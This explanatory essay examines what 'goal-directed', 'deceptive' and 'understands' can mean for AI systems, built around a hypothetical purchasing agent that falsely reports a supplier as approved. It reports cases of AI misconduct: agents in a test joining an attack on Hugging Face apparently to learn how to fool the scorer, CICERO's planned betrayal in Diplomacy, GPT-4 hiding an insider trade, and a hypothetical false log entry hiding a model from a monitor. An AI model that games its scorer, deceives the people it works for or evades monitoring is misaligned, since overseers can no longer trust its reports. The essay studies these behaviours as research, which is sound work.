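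Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also train models to be brief or to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals very well. In that case, a low score would show that the model had more than one goal. A thermostat would presumably score close to 1, because it has very few abilities and always uses them.

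These models are now old, and their tasks were short. But in July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents worked for days on tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

### What motivated the agents that attacked Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test, about 700 AI agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ascribes a goal to the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test, and not by stealing the answers.

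The agents' behavior is part of the evidence. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. (OpenAI hadn't included this check.) They would have had little reason to continue if they only wanted the answers. If they wanted to know how to fool the scorer, it made sense to look for information about it and to lose interest when they found none. Activity fell sharply, and METR gives the lack of useful results as one reason, but many of the agents' runs had also ended by then.

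This is the kind of evidence the intentional stance requires, since one goal predicts the agents' behaviour better than another. Their behaviour also easily satisfies the 1943 definition, because they changed their approach when something didn't work.

The evidence is weaker on the third definition. A direct test would be to tell some agents that the scorer looks only at the answer, and see whether they still try to find out how it works. METR's investigators couldn't run this test on the main model involved because they had no access to it. They did find that most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. This is expected if the agents were adapting to what their actions could achieve, but nobody had assigned the impossible tasks as an experiment.

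The agents often wrote about fooling the scorer in their reasoning, so that reasoning is an obvious place to look for a representation of the goal. To show that the reasoning guided their actions, researchers would have to alter it and rerun the agents, as in *Project Ariadne*. None of the evidence shows that the agents consciously wanted anything. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" on discovering that it could communicate with others, but models learn from text in which people write the same thing.

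The claim is also about the attack as a whole, and the individual agents may have had other goals. METR found that they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, although some of these believed they could no longer pass anyway. The investigators had six days to examine over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. "Seemed" is therefore a reasonable word, even on the liberal definitions.

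### What people can still disagree about

Suppose all three explain what they mean by "goal-directed". The auditor means that she can predict what the purchasing agent does from a goal, the engineer means that the agent would adapt if its actions had different effects, and the head of purchasing means that it consciously wants something. They can then all accept that the agent is goal-directed in one sense and not in another. They may still disagree about what the agent would write on the reversed form, but they can find out by running the agent.

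People can also agree on a definition and disagree about which goal the agent has. An agent that writes "approved" might be trying to get the order through, to please the manager or to finish quickly, and it could produce the same log with any of these goals. METR's conclusion was mainly about which goal the agents had. Someone could accept that the agents were pursuing a goal and still think the goal was to get the answers.

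Another disagreement is about where the system ends. Suppose the agent fails the engineer's test by writing "approved" even when this blocks the order. But its developers trained it by rewarding it whenever an order went through, and training it with the reversed form would have produced a different agent. Under the definition from Kenton and colleagues, the engineer is then right that the agent alone is not goal-directed, but the auditor could be right that the agent together with its training is. To prevent more false reports, the company needs to know about the training, whichever usage of the word it adopts.

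The reruns can't settle the head of purchasing's question about consciousness. Finding a representation of the goal inside the model wouldn't settle it either, since a satnav also represents its goal. But she doesn't need the answer to predict what the agent will write on the next form.

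## What "deceptive" could mean

Under the traditional philosophical definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Most researchers who study deception by AI systems prefer not to rely on claims about what these systems believe or intend, so they replace the belief condition, the intention condition, or both with something easier to check. If they dropped these conditions without replacing them, every honest mistake that misled someone would count as deception. The definitions below differ mainly in the replacements they use.

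Many researchers don't formally define deception. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games had no formal definition of it.

### Signals that benefit the sender

Females of some *Photuris* firefly species imitate the flashes that females of other species use to answer males. A male flies over to mate, and the *Photuris* female eats him. Biologists call this deception without asking whether a firefly intends anything. On the functional account, which goes back to work by Richard Dawkins and John Krebs in 1978, a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds as though some condition holds when it doesn't, and the response benefits the sender. This definition requires a benefit to the sender where the traditional definition requires intention. The benefit also explains why the false signal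 exists, since natural selection preserves signals that benefit the sender. An opossum that plays dead meets this definition too, if the predator loses interest.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, adapt the account to AI. A signaller sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

- the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain
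- the action is a rational one for the receiver, given the belief
- the belief differs from the signaller's own belief.

The receiver can be a person, another AI system or even a program that marks the system's work.

A firefly gains a meal from a false flash, but it is hard to say what the purchasing agent gains when an order goes through. The nearest equivalent is reward during training, which may have reinforced false reports as meals reinforced false flashes, but a trained model usually receives no reward while it works. Chen and colleagues allow the gain to be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect, so few false signals would fail the condition.

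The condition about belief has a different problem, which is that anyone applying the definition has to say what the model believes, even though Chen and colleagues want to avoid claims about its intentions. They also compare the receiver's belief with the signaller's rather than with the facts. Suppose the supplier gained approval this morning and the agent's list is out of date. The manager who reads "approved" then believes something true, but by the definition the agent may still have deceived her. Elsewhere Chen and colleagues describe deception as inducing false beliefs, which the agent didn't do here.

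They are more helpful on how to distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model makes things up without any strategy. They suggest looking for three signs of strategy: the false statement becomes more likely when it brings a benefit, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. A model that invents a reference and happens to please the user shows no strategy, but one that reliably invents references where they win the user's trust does, and we can establish this without looking for an intention.

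### Patterns of false belief

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition relies on a pattern of behaviour instead of an intention, and doesn't require the system to have literal beliefs or goals. The paper says that, for reducing risk, the relevant question is whether the system behaves in ways we would call deceptive in a human.

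Their main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and tried to train to be honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO had agreed to the invasion before it made the promise to England, so it didn't simply change plans afterward.

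Park and colleagues also count chatbots as deceptive when they repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. The chatbot says this because people wrote it in the training text. But hardly anyone would say that a man who repeats what his grandmother told him about knuckles is deceiving us. The test of what we would call deceptive in a human is therefore stricter than the definition it is meant to explain.

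Because the definition requires a pattern, one purchasing log can't satisfy it. *AgentDecept*, by contrast, judges each run separately. An agent is deceptive if the record of the run shows that it told the user something materially misleading about the task, its actions or their outcome. The test expressly makes no claim about intent, but its exceptions depend on the agent's knowledge. An agent that relied on a corrupted result from another program isn't deceptive if it had no reason to notice the corruption, and silence counts as concealment only if the agent knew the fact it left out.

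*Fig* (2026), a system for eliciting behaviours from groups of agents, uses a much narrower rule. The agent must try to maintain a false belief over several turns, adapting what it says and does to preserve it. A single false word on a form doesn't count, even if it was deliberate.

### Intention that shows in behaviour

Francis Ward and his co-authors keep the word "intentionally" and define it so that an experimenter can test for it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if

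- S intentionally causes T's decision
- T believes the proposition, and it is false
- S does not believe it.

An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. It *intends* an outcome if it acted as it did to secure that outcome. As a test, suppose the outcome were guaranteed anyway. If the agent would then have been content to do something else, it intended the outcome.

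Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The army knows which it is, but its opponent sees only whether it defends or retreats. The army gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak army, and attacks any army that retreats. The table gives the weak army's points.

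| What the weak army does | Opponent attacks if it retreats | Opponent never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defends | 2 | 2 |
| Retreats | 1 | 3 |

The weak army does better by defending than by retreating. If it were safe from attack, it would do better by retreating, so it defends with the intention of preventing an attack. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak. The opponent therefore falsely believes that the army is strong, and the army has deceived it.

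S can meet the condition on its own belief by having no belief either way. The army defends whether it is strong or weak, so its strength makes no difference to its behaviour, and by the definition it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The condition requires only that it not believe it is strong. A salesman who tells every customer that the car has had one owner, and never checks, would also meet the condition. On the traditional definition, to deceive them he would have to know or believe that the car has had more.

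Starace and colleagues adopt Ward's definition and call it "functional" and "behavioral rather than mentalistic". Its first clause contains the word "intentionally", but this is consistent with their description because the word has a technical sense here that refers only to what the agent would do in other circumstances. Someone who reads the three clauses without the glossary will probably take "intentionally" in its everyday sense. LaCroix and his co-authors warned about this kind of definition.

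Starace and colleagues change the meaning of "intentionally" again when they apply the definition to algorithms. They assess intent at the level of design, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This test suits a program built to bluff at cards but is rather badly suited to the cases that worry them most, since they stress that nobody designed or trained those models to deceive. If nobody designed the purchasing agent to misreport suppliers, the misreporting is unintentional by the design test, though it could still be intentional by Ward's test.

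Ward's definition usefully covers deception by true statements. Starace and colleagues describe a deceptive game character that relied on misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time. A program that checks statements for falsehood would miss nearly all of this deception.

### Generalized belief and desire

Thormann argues in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that behavioural definitions can count honest mistakes as deception. In Thormann's example, it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday. She tells John that they are late for the Tuesday seminar, and he laughs at her for getting the day wrong. She hates this, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday. Mary caused John's false belief to stop him laughing at her, but we would say that she made a mistake, because she believed it was Tuesday too.

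A language model could do the same. Suppose that Unicode has no seahorse emoji, but people on internet forums say it does, and a model has learned this error from them. The model tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post to convince her, because it has learned to give answers that satisfy people.

To exclude such cases without claiming that models have beliefs like ours, Thormann defines two simpler states. A *g-belief* that p and a *g-desire* that q are states that together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. The two must be separable, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A thermostat has both, in a very limited way. It can g-believe that the room is at 17 degrees and g-desire that it be at 20, and it behaves differently if either number changes. A table has neither, because it does the same thing whatever happens.

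"Function" here refers to a state's history. The state exists because a designer intended it to cause such behaviour or because it was useful in training. A g-belief can therefore be false and still have its function, just as an injured eye still has the function of seeing.

On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives another agent if

- its behaviour causes the other agent to believe something false, or prevents it from learning the truth
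- the system g-believes that the thing is false
- the behaviour results from a g-desire that the other agent believe it, together with a g-belief that this behaviour will have that effect.

Mary and the seahorse model don't meet the condition on what the deceiver believes. The thermostat can't deceive anyone, because its states are only about temperature. An opossum that plays dead whenever a predator appears gives no evidence of a g-desire to fool the predator, since it always responds to the same stimulus in the same way.

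Thormann acknowledges that researchers have found little of this in language models. The best evidence he cites comes from an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who told models to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. Each of the four combinations produced a distinguishable pattern of activity inside the models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the late-stage pattern for lying with the one for honesty, the models answered honestly. So the pattern helped cause the lies, but the experimenters had asked for them. Thormann wants to know whether a model also represents the effect of its answer on the listener. He suggests looking for such a representation at the end of a deceptive answer and then disrupting it. If the model becomes worse at deceiving, the representation probably contributed to the deception.

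He doesn't object to calling the seahorse answer deceptive in a minimal sense. But he claims that strategic deception is the more useful category for judging risk, because a system that tracks what its listeners believe can adapt to each of them and is more likely to succeed. That seems right for a single conversation, but a crude habit of saying something false, in a chatbot with millions of users, could still mislead far more people than one well-chosen lie.

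### How the purchasing agent scores

The original log doesn't show whether the agent writes "approved" on every form or only when the truth would block the order. The table gives scores for both possibilities and the further evidence each definition requires.

| Definition | Always writes "approved" | Writes it only where the truth would block the order | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
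| Animal signalling | Yes, if the habit survived training because it got orders through | Yes, on the same condition | What training rewarded |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, if the pattern comes from pursuing something other than truth | Yes, on the same condition | Many runs, and what training rewarded |
| Chen and colleagues | Doubtful, as it is no more likely to do so where this pays | Yes, if the agent gains something | What the agent gains, and whether the pattern recurs |
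| *AgentDecept* | Yes | Yes | Whether another program gave it a wrong status after it made its notes |
| *Fig* | No | Not yet | What it tells the manager when she asks again |
| Ward, as in Sahbane and colleagues | No | Yes | A rerun in which she will sign whatever the form says |
| Thormann | No | Not yet | Whether it keeps track of what the manager believes |
| *Lessons from a Chimp* | Yes, if it privately represents the true status | Yes, on the same condition | Whether it relies on the true status elsewhere |

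The log comes closest to settling whether the system was deceptive under *AgentDecept*, since it contains both the true status and the false report. Under Ward's definition, one rerun could change the answer, and the same rerun would also distinguish between the auditor's account and the engineer's.

Another experiment is needed to separate Ward's definition from Thormann's. The experimenter tells the agent that the manager has just read the list of approved suppliers. Writing "approved" will no longer fool her, so an agent that keeps track of her beliefs has a reason to tell the truth or try something else. An agent that has only learned that "approved" gets forms signed will write it as before. This second agent can intend to get her signature, in Ward's sense, without representing what she thinks.

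### What went wrong in ape-language research

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". People took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new. But she may just have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both, and nobody had worked out how often such apt pairs would occur by chance.

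Herbert Terrace was teaching a chimpanzee called Nim to sign, and at first hoped to take him to the jungle as an interpreter. After watching hours of video, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. In his most famous "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim asked for an orange over and over.

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that research on deception and scheming by AI systems was repeating these mistakes. One of its examples is an often-repeated story about GPT-4. Park and colleagues report that GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by pretending to be a human with a vision disability. Summerfield and his colleagues point out that a researcher suggested the website where GPT-4 found this person, and did the browsing for it. The full prompts aren't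 public, so we don't know what other hints it had. This makes the story weak evidence of what GPT-4 would do on its own, though it doesn't show that anyone suggested the lie.

They also ask for control conditions. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an instruction to shut down may simply have received conflicting instructions. They suggest comparing it with a model that has to recommend one dessert but has read that another is better. For the purchasing agent, the form on which the supplier's status has no effect would be such a control.

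They advise caution with the word "deception" unless experimenters can show that a system both misleads someone and privately represents the truth. They recommend Ward's paper for its careful definition, although it doesn't require the deceiver to represent the truth at all. If a model writes that it had better hide something, they consider that suggestive but not conclusive, because what a model writes may only partly reflect the process that produced its answer.

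They reject the argument that we should accept any kind of evidence for AI deception because it could be catastrophic. They say that judging evidence by the stakes leads to groupthink, and that weak claims damage the whole field's credibility. They are right about what researchers should conclude, but people often have to act before they can conclude anything. We leave a building when the fire alarm rings, before we know whether there is a fire. A company can likewise suspend an agent after one false report and say only that the report was false. Park and colleagues made a related point in 2023, that debates about definitions are little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs and undermine trust anyway.

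Summerfield and his co-authors also objected that many experiments used contrived stories that invited bad behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face, a real company, has since weakened that objection somewhat, but their question about what such agents represent internally is still unanswered.

### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, preprint, September 2026) describes a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program trades and hides it. The example shows that an output can look like deceit when nothing in the system chose it for its effect on anyone. The preprint also describes four ways researchers can read too much into such outputs.

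- **Deferred commitment.** Someone treats a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. If you ask a model to pick a secret number and reply only "DONE", it may later tell you that the number was 7 although it had settled on nothing before you asked. The manager who asks the agent why it wrote "approved" may likewise get a reason that the agent made up on the spot.
- **Selection misattribution.** Someone takes the word a model produced for the word it favoured. A model gives every possible next word a score, and software usually then picks one partly at random. The agent could favour "unapproved" by 70% to 30% and still write "approved".
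- **Utility misattribution.** A model does favour a false statement, and someone assumes that this is because the statement pays. Shkolnikov would compare denying a trade that took place, which protects the profit, with confessing to one that didn't, which gains nothing. Only a model that favours the profitable falsehood over the pointless one gives evidence of deceit.
- **Emergence misattribution.** Someone credits the model with inventing a strategy that came from its training text or its instructions.

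The test for selection looks at which answer scores highest, so it could miss an agent that deceives only some of the time, as good poker players deliberately do when they bluff. Suppose the agent writes "approved" in 30% of runs where the truth would block the order and in 2% of runs where it wouldn't. The truthful answer scores highest in both situations, but the false one is 15 times as common when the truth would block the order. Comparing the two rates, as in the test for utility, would reveal this.

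Where a strategy came from matters more for blame than for whether there was deception. Someone who knowingly reads a swindler's script over the phone deceives the listener, even though he didn't write it. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows for this, since it requires an intent to mislead and an objective, but the objective may come from outside the system.

Shkolnikov applies the point to an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager under pressure, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its boss. The prompt didn't tell GPT-4 to lie, but it supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity, so he concludes that the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 formed a deceptive objective independently. Even if he is right, the result can still be worrying, since companies also give their agents roles, pressure and opportunities.

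Shkolnikov ran guessing games and stock-trading experiments on two families of models. He reports that deceptive-looking behaviour sometimes arose without the mechanism that would make it deceptive. But other experiments provided direct evidence that a model's preference for a deceptive answer can depend on what the recipient knows. This is close to what Thormann's definition requires, though it doesn't by itself show that the model wants the recipient to believe anything.

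### When the law requires intent

American law has long used different standards of deception for different purposes. In 1983 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, said it would treat a business practice as deceptive if the practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and was material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The Commission doesn't have to show that the business intended to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled.

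A plaintiff suing for fraud generally has to prove much more. The defendant must have made a false statement about something material, known it was false or not cared whether it was true, and intended the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must also have justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss.

The difference fits the purpose of each standard. A false label misleads shoppers whether the manufacturer lied or misread a laboratory report, and the Commission's basic remedy is to order the business to stop. A finding of fraud is a judgment that someone behaved dishonestly, and it can lead to punitive damages. Likewise, when the Commission seeks civil penalties from a business for breaking one of its rules on deceptive practices, it has to show that the business knew it was breaking the rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply that it knew.

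This is an example of what the discretionary view recommends, since practical interests decide how much the law requires. It also helps that lawyers use separate words, so calling a label "deceptive" under the Commission's standard doesn't imply that the manufacturer committed fraud. If the firm that sells the purchasing agent advertises the agent's reports as accurate, the Commission could act on the false reports without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs. A court hearing a fraud claim would ask what the people at the firm knew and intended.

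California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, is less clear about which meaning of "deceptive" it uses. Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. One kind of incident is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" but not "deceptive techniques".

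The words "to subvert" could refer to the model's aim or to the result of what it did. Suppose a model writes a false log entry that hides its activity from a monitor. A developer that takes "to subvert" to mean an aim might not report the entry, because it couldn't establish what the entry was for. Finding out whether the model has g-beliefs about its developers could take much longer than 15 days. The reports exist to warn the state of danger, and taking the words to mean the result serves that purpose better, as the Commission's standard does for consumers. The European Union's AI Act is more explicit, banning harmful deceptive techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour.

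### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The press also cited deception as a reason, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the definition of deception it used in its tests.

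Outsiders therefore can't tell what the tests found. The model may have reported unfinished work as finished, which *AgentDecept* counts as deception, or it may have adjusted its statements to what the testers knew, which is what someone using Thormann's definition would look for. OpenAI may not have needed to distinguish these to postpone the release, because relying on the model's false reports is unsafe in either case. But the difference matters to anyone trying to fix the model. Penalising false reports might correct a habit of overclaiming, but if the model keeps track of what its testers know, the same penalties might teach it to make only the false reports they can't detect.

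## What "understands" could mean

In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, researchers who work on language software answered a survey question about whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports that 51% of 480 people agreed and 49% disagreed. But *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), the paper that presents the survey, reports results for only 327 of those 480 people, the ones who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. The 51% is therefore probably a share of that smaller group.

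The item was about what some model could do, so respondents didn't have to judge the models of the time. They also had to decide for themselves which senses of "understand" are non-trivial. Someone who thinks understanding a word means using it appropriately could agree with the item, and someone who thinks it requires having seen or touched things could disagree, even if both expected such a model to write exactly the same sentences.

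### What the word covers in people

An employee who understands the rule about approved suppliers can usually do several things, so her manager seldom has to ask about each one. The table lists these abilities separately, with a suggested test of each for the purchasing agent.

| Component | How an employee shows it | A test for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Apt use of language | She answers questions about the rule sensibly | Ask about the rule in unusual words |
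| Transfer | She applies it to a kind of purchase nobody mentioned | Give it an order split between an approved and an unapproved supplier |
| Causal model | She can predict what would happen if the company dropped the rule | Change one thing in a simulated company and ask what else will change |
| Grasp of explanations | She knows why the rule exists | Give it an approved supplier that has just been convicted of fraud |
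| Contact | She has dealt with suppliers, or heard about them from people who have | Trace where its information about suppliers came from |
| Experience | She knows how it feels to be cheated | No accepted test |

The evidence on language models is much better for some of these than for others.

### Using language and solving new problems

Apt use of language is the least disputed component of understanding. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, write that models reached near-perfect scores on tests of language understanding so quickly that researchers kept having to write harder ones. Chatbots have also made strange mistakes, such as listing glue and rocks as pizza ingredients. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, points out that even an English speaker who had never heard of pizza wouldn't do that.

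A model can score well on a test by using shortcuts, so it matters whether its performance transfers. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument and picks the statement that fits it. One argument was that someone who stole a car at 17 should still be allowed to vote, and the model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". An early language model called BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers later noticed that words like "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that such words no longer helped, BERT did little better than guessing.

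The psychologist Tomer Ullman found something similar in 2023 with a test of whether children can track other people's beliefs. In the test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what this person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 passed, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, it often still answered as though the person couldn't see the popcorn. In 2025, Pi and colleagues found that many of the mistakes models make on such altered tests disappeared when the story stated that a person can see into a transparent bag. So some of what looked like a failure to track beliefs was a failure to recognize that people can see into transparent bags, which belongs under a different component.

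More recent results on transfer are stronger but uneven. In 2025, language models performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new each year, so the models couldn't simply have memorised the answers. That year, Shojaee and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length failed on larger versions of logic puzzles, and concluded that these models don't think. Keller and Eisenmann object that this treats thinking as all-or-nothing. A person who can solve a puzzle with five pieces but not with fifteen has still understood something about it.

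### Models of causes, and explanations

Researchers can look for a causal model inside a system as well as test its answers. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without any picture of the board. The experimenters could still read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Another model learned from taxi journeys and became good at predicting routes, but its predictions implied a map with impossible streets, and a driver using that map might do well until a road was closed.

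In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that Dallas is in. The model first identified the state as Texas and then the capital as Austin. This is good evidence that it hadn't just stored "Austin" as the answer to that question. But this tracing method works only for some prompts, and knowing which state a city is in isn't the same as knowing what causes what. The philosopher James Woodward connects understanding with being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. To show that a model has this ability, researchers would have to find that it correctly predicts how a change in one thing affects others, and that its internal model produces those predictions.

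A model's grasp of explanations is harder to test, because it can repeat explanations from textbooks. The Olympiad results are some evidence of more than repetition, at least in mathematics, since contestants have to write proofs. But a proof can show that something is true without explaining why. The approved supplier with a fraud conviction would be a better test for the purchasing agent. The wording of the rule allows the order, but anyone who knows that the rule is there to prevent fraud would stop and ask. If the agent can recite that reason but places the order anyway, it is repeating the explanation without understanding it.

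### From form to meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, because doing so requires contact with something outside language. They defined form as the marks and sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate.

In their best-known example, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies usually follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

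Today's chatbots would give her some usable advice. The octopus failed partly because the islanders had never discussed bears, whereas a chatbot's training text contains plenty about them. The main reply is that people write about the world, so text preserves some of the world's structure. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, cite experiments in which models that had never seen a colour represented colours in an arrangement that corresponds to how people perceive them. Bender and Koller could answer that knowing orange lies between red and yellow doesn't tell you which colour any of them is.

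Another reply, in line with Mandelkern and Linzen's view of names, is that models have indirect contact with the world through the people who wrote the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that this requires intentions that models lack, and other critics say that it requires bodily senses. Stokhof, who is also sceptical, claims that a system trained on random grammatical sentences would have the same structure and function as one trained on real texts. But a model trained on random sentences could not have learned that Dallas is in Texas, so the two would function differently in at least one respect that matters here.

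Bender and Koller's conclusion was about systems trained only on form, but many current models also learn from images and people's ratings of their answers. The purchasing agent can look up a supplier's status and place an order that leads to a delivery. It has more contact with suppliers than the octopus had with bears, though that contact is indirect.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes back answers that seem to come from a Chinese speaker. Searle thought it obvious that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Like the man, a computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

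The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that one head could then contain two sets of abilities, and that the man, when asked in English, can report on only one. Describing the room in more detail wouldn't settle the disagreement.

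Van Dijk and colleagues object that Searle's argument depends on "real" understanding without explaining what it is. Presumably a real speaker would have knowledge, beliefs and intentions that the man lacks. But if such a speaker took his place, the people outside wouldn't notice any difference.

The six components help explain why the story is persuasive. The room uses language aptly by stipulation. To do so for long, it would also have to cope with unforeseen questions and keep track of what causes what, so the book would have to contain something like a causal model. The man obviously lacks both contact, since he has no idea which symbol stands for rice, and the experience of following what someone says. Someone who thinks neither is essential to understanding can admit that the man lacks both and still say that the system understands.

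Experience matters more for understanding some things than others. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word perfectly well. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is a tickle, which a language model can write about but has never felt. An employee, by contrast, can understand a purchasing rule without ever having felt cheated. Chen and colleagues add that experience may be a way of acquiring understanding without being part of it. Perhaps people can form an accurate model of love only by being in love, but their understanding consists of the model alone. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so we can't learn anything about it from the experiments with Othello and Dallas.

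### Whether the researchers disagreed about facts

The 2022 survey had no question about what respondents meant by "understand", so its results can't show whether they expected different things of a text-only model or only used the word differently. Two later surveys included questions about related words.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, and got 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% of respondents thought that current systems were intelligent, but they largely agreed about what intelligence involves. About 86% chose generalisation as a criterion, and 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning, with no significant differences between fields on these three criteria. For each criterion, between 54% and 59% of respondents thought that current systems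 lacked it.

This suggests that people weren't simply using "intelligent" to mean different things. However, the survey defined generalisation as successfully handling new types of data and situations, and people who accept this definition can still disagree about how new the situations must be. The about 16% of respondents who aimed to build intelligent systems were more likely to call current ones intelligent. They may know more about what the systems can do, or set a lower standard. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it. Many stopped after the questions about themselves, and Højer and colleagues suspect that some found it hard to say what they mean by "intelligent".

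*Defining Knowledge* (2024) reports a survey of philosophers and computer scientists about whether language models know things.

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do they know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

More people in both groups said yes to the second question, so some of those who said no to the first were probably thinking of the faults of current models. But the gap between the groups grew from 23 to 31 percentage points on the second question, and it should have shrunk if they disagreed only about current models. This is some evidence that they use "know" differently. They could also have different theories of what it takes to know something, which is harder to distinguish from a difference in usage.

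A better survey would use Chalmers's method and ban the disputed word, "understand". It could ask researchers whether a text-only model could solve new kinds of problem, predict the effects of a change, and so on for each component. If those who agreed with the 2022 statement gave the same answers as those who disagreed, the split was mostly about the word.

### How "Machine understanding" divides the concept

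Chen and colleagues offer a framework for asking such questions one at a time. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and want people to specify both. The question "Does the agent understand the rule?" could be about the trained model alone, which has never seen the supplier list, or about the model with access to the list. It could also be about the agent and the manager together, who might correctly handle cases that neither could alone.

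They then divide accounts of understanding into two main families. *Ability-based* accounts define understanding as performing well in certain ways, and *model-based* accounts define it as having the right internal representations or processes. People can add requirements to either, such as that the system got its abilities through the right sort of history or that it has certain experiences. Roughly, apt language and transfer are abilities, a causal model is internal, contact is a matter of history, and grasp of explanations could belong to either family.

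Two imaginary programs show why the division matters. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances, and EQUATION calculates

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on a certain test EQUATION gets 76% right and LOOK-UP 83%. Dr Benchmark says that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scores higher. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. They agree on every fact about the two programs. Dr Benchmark takes the score to *be* understanding, while Dr Decode takes it as indirect evidence of something inside.

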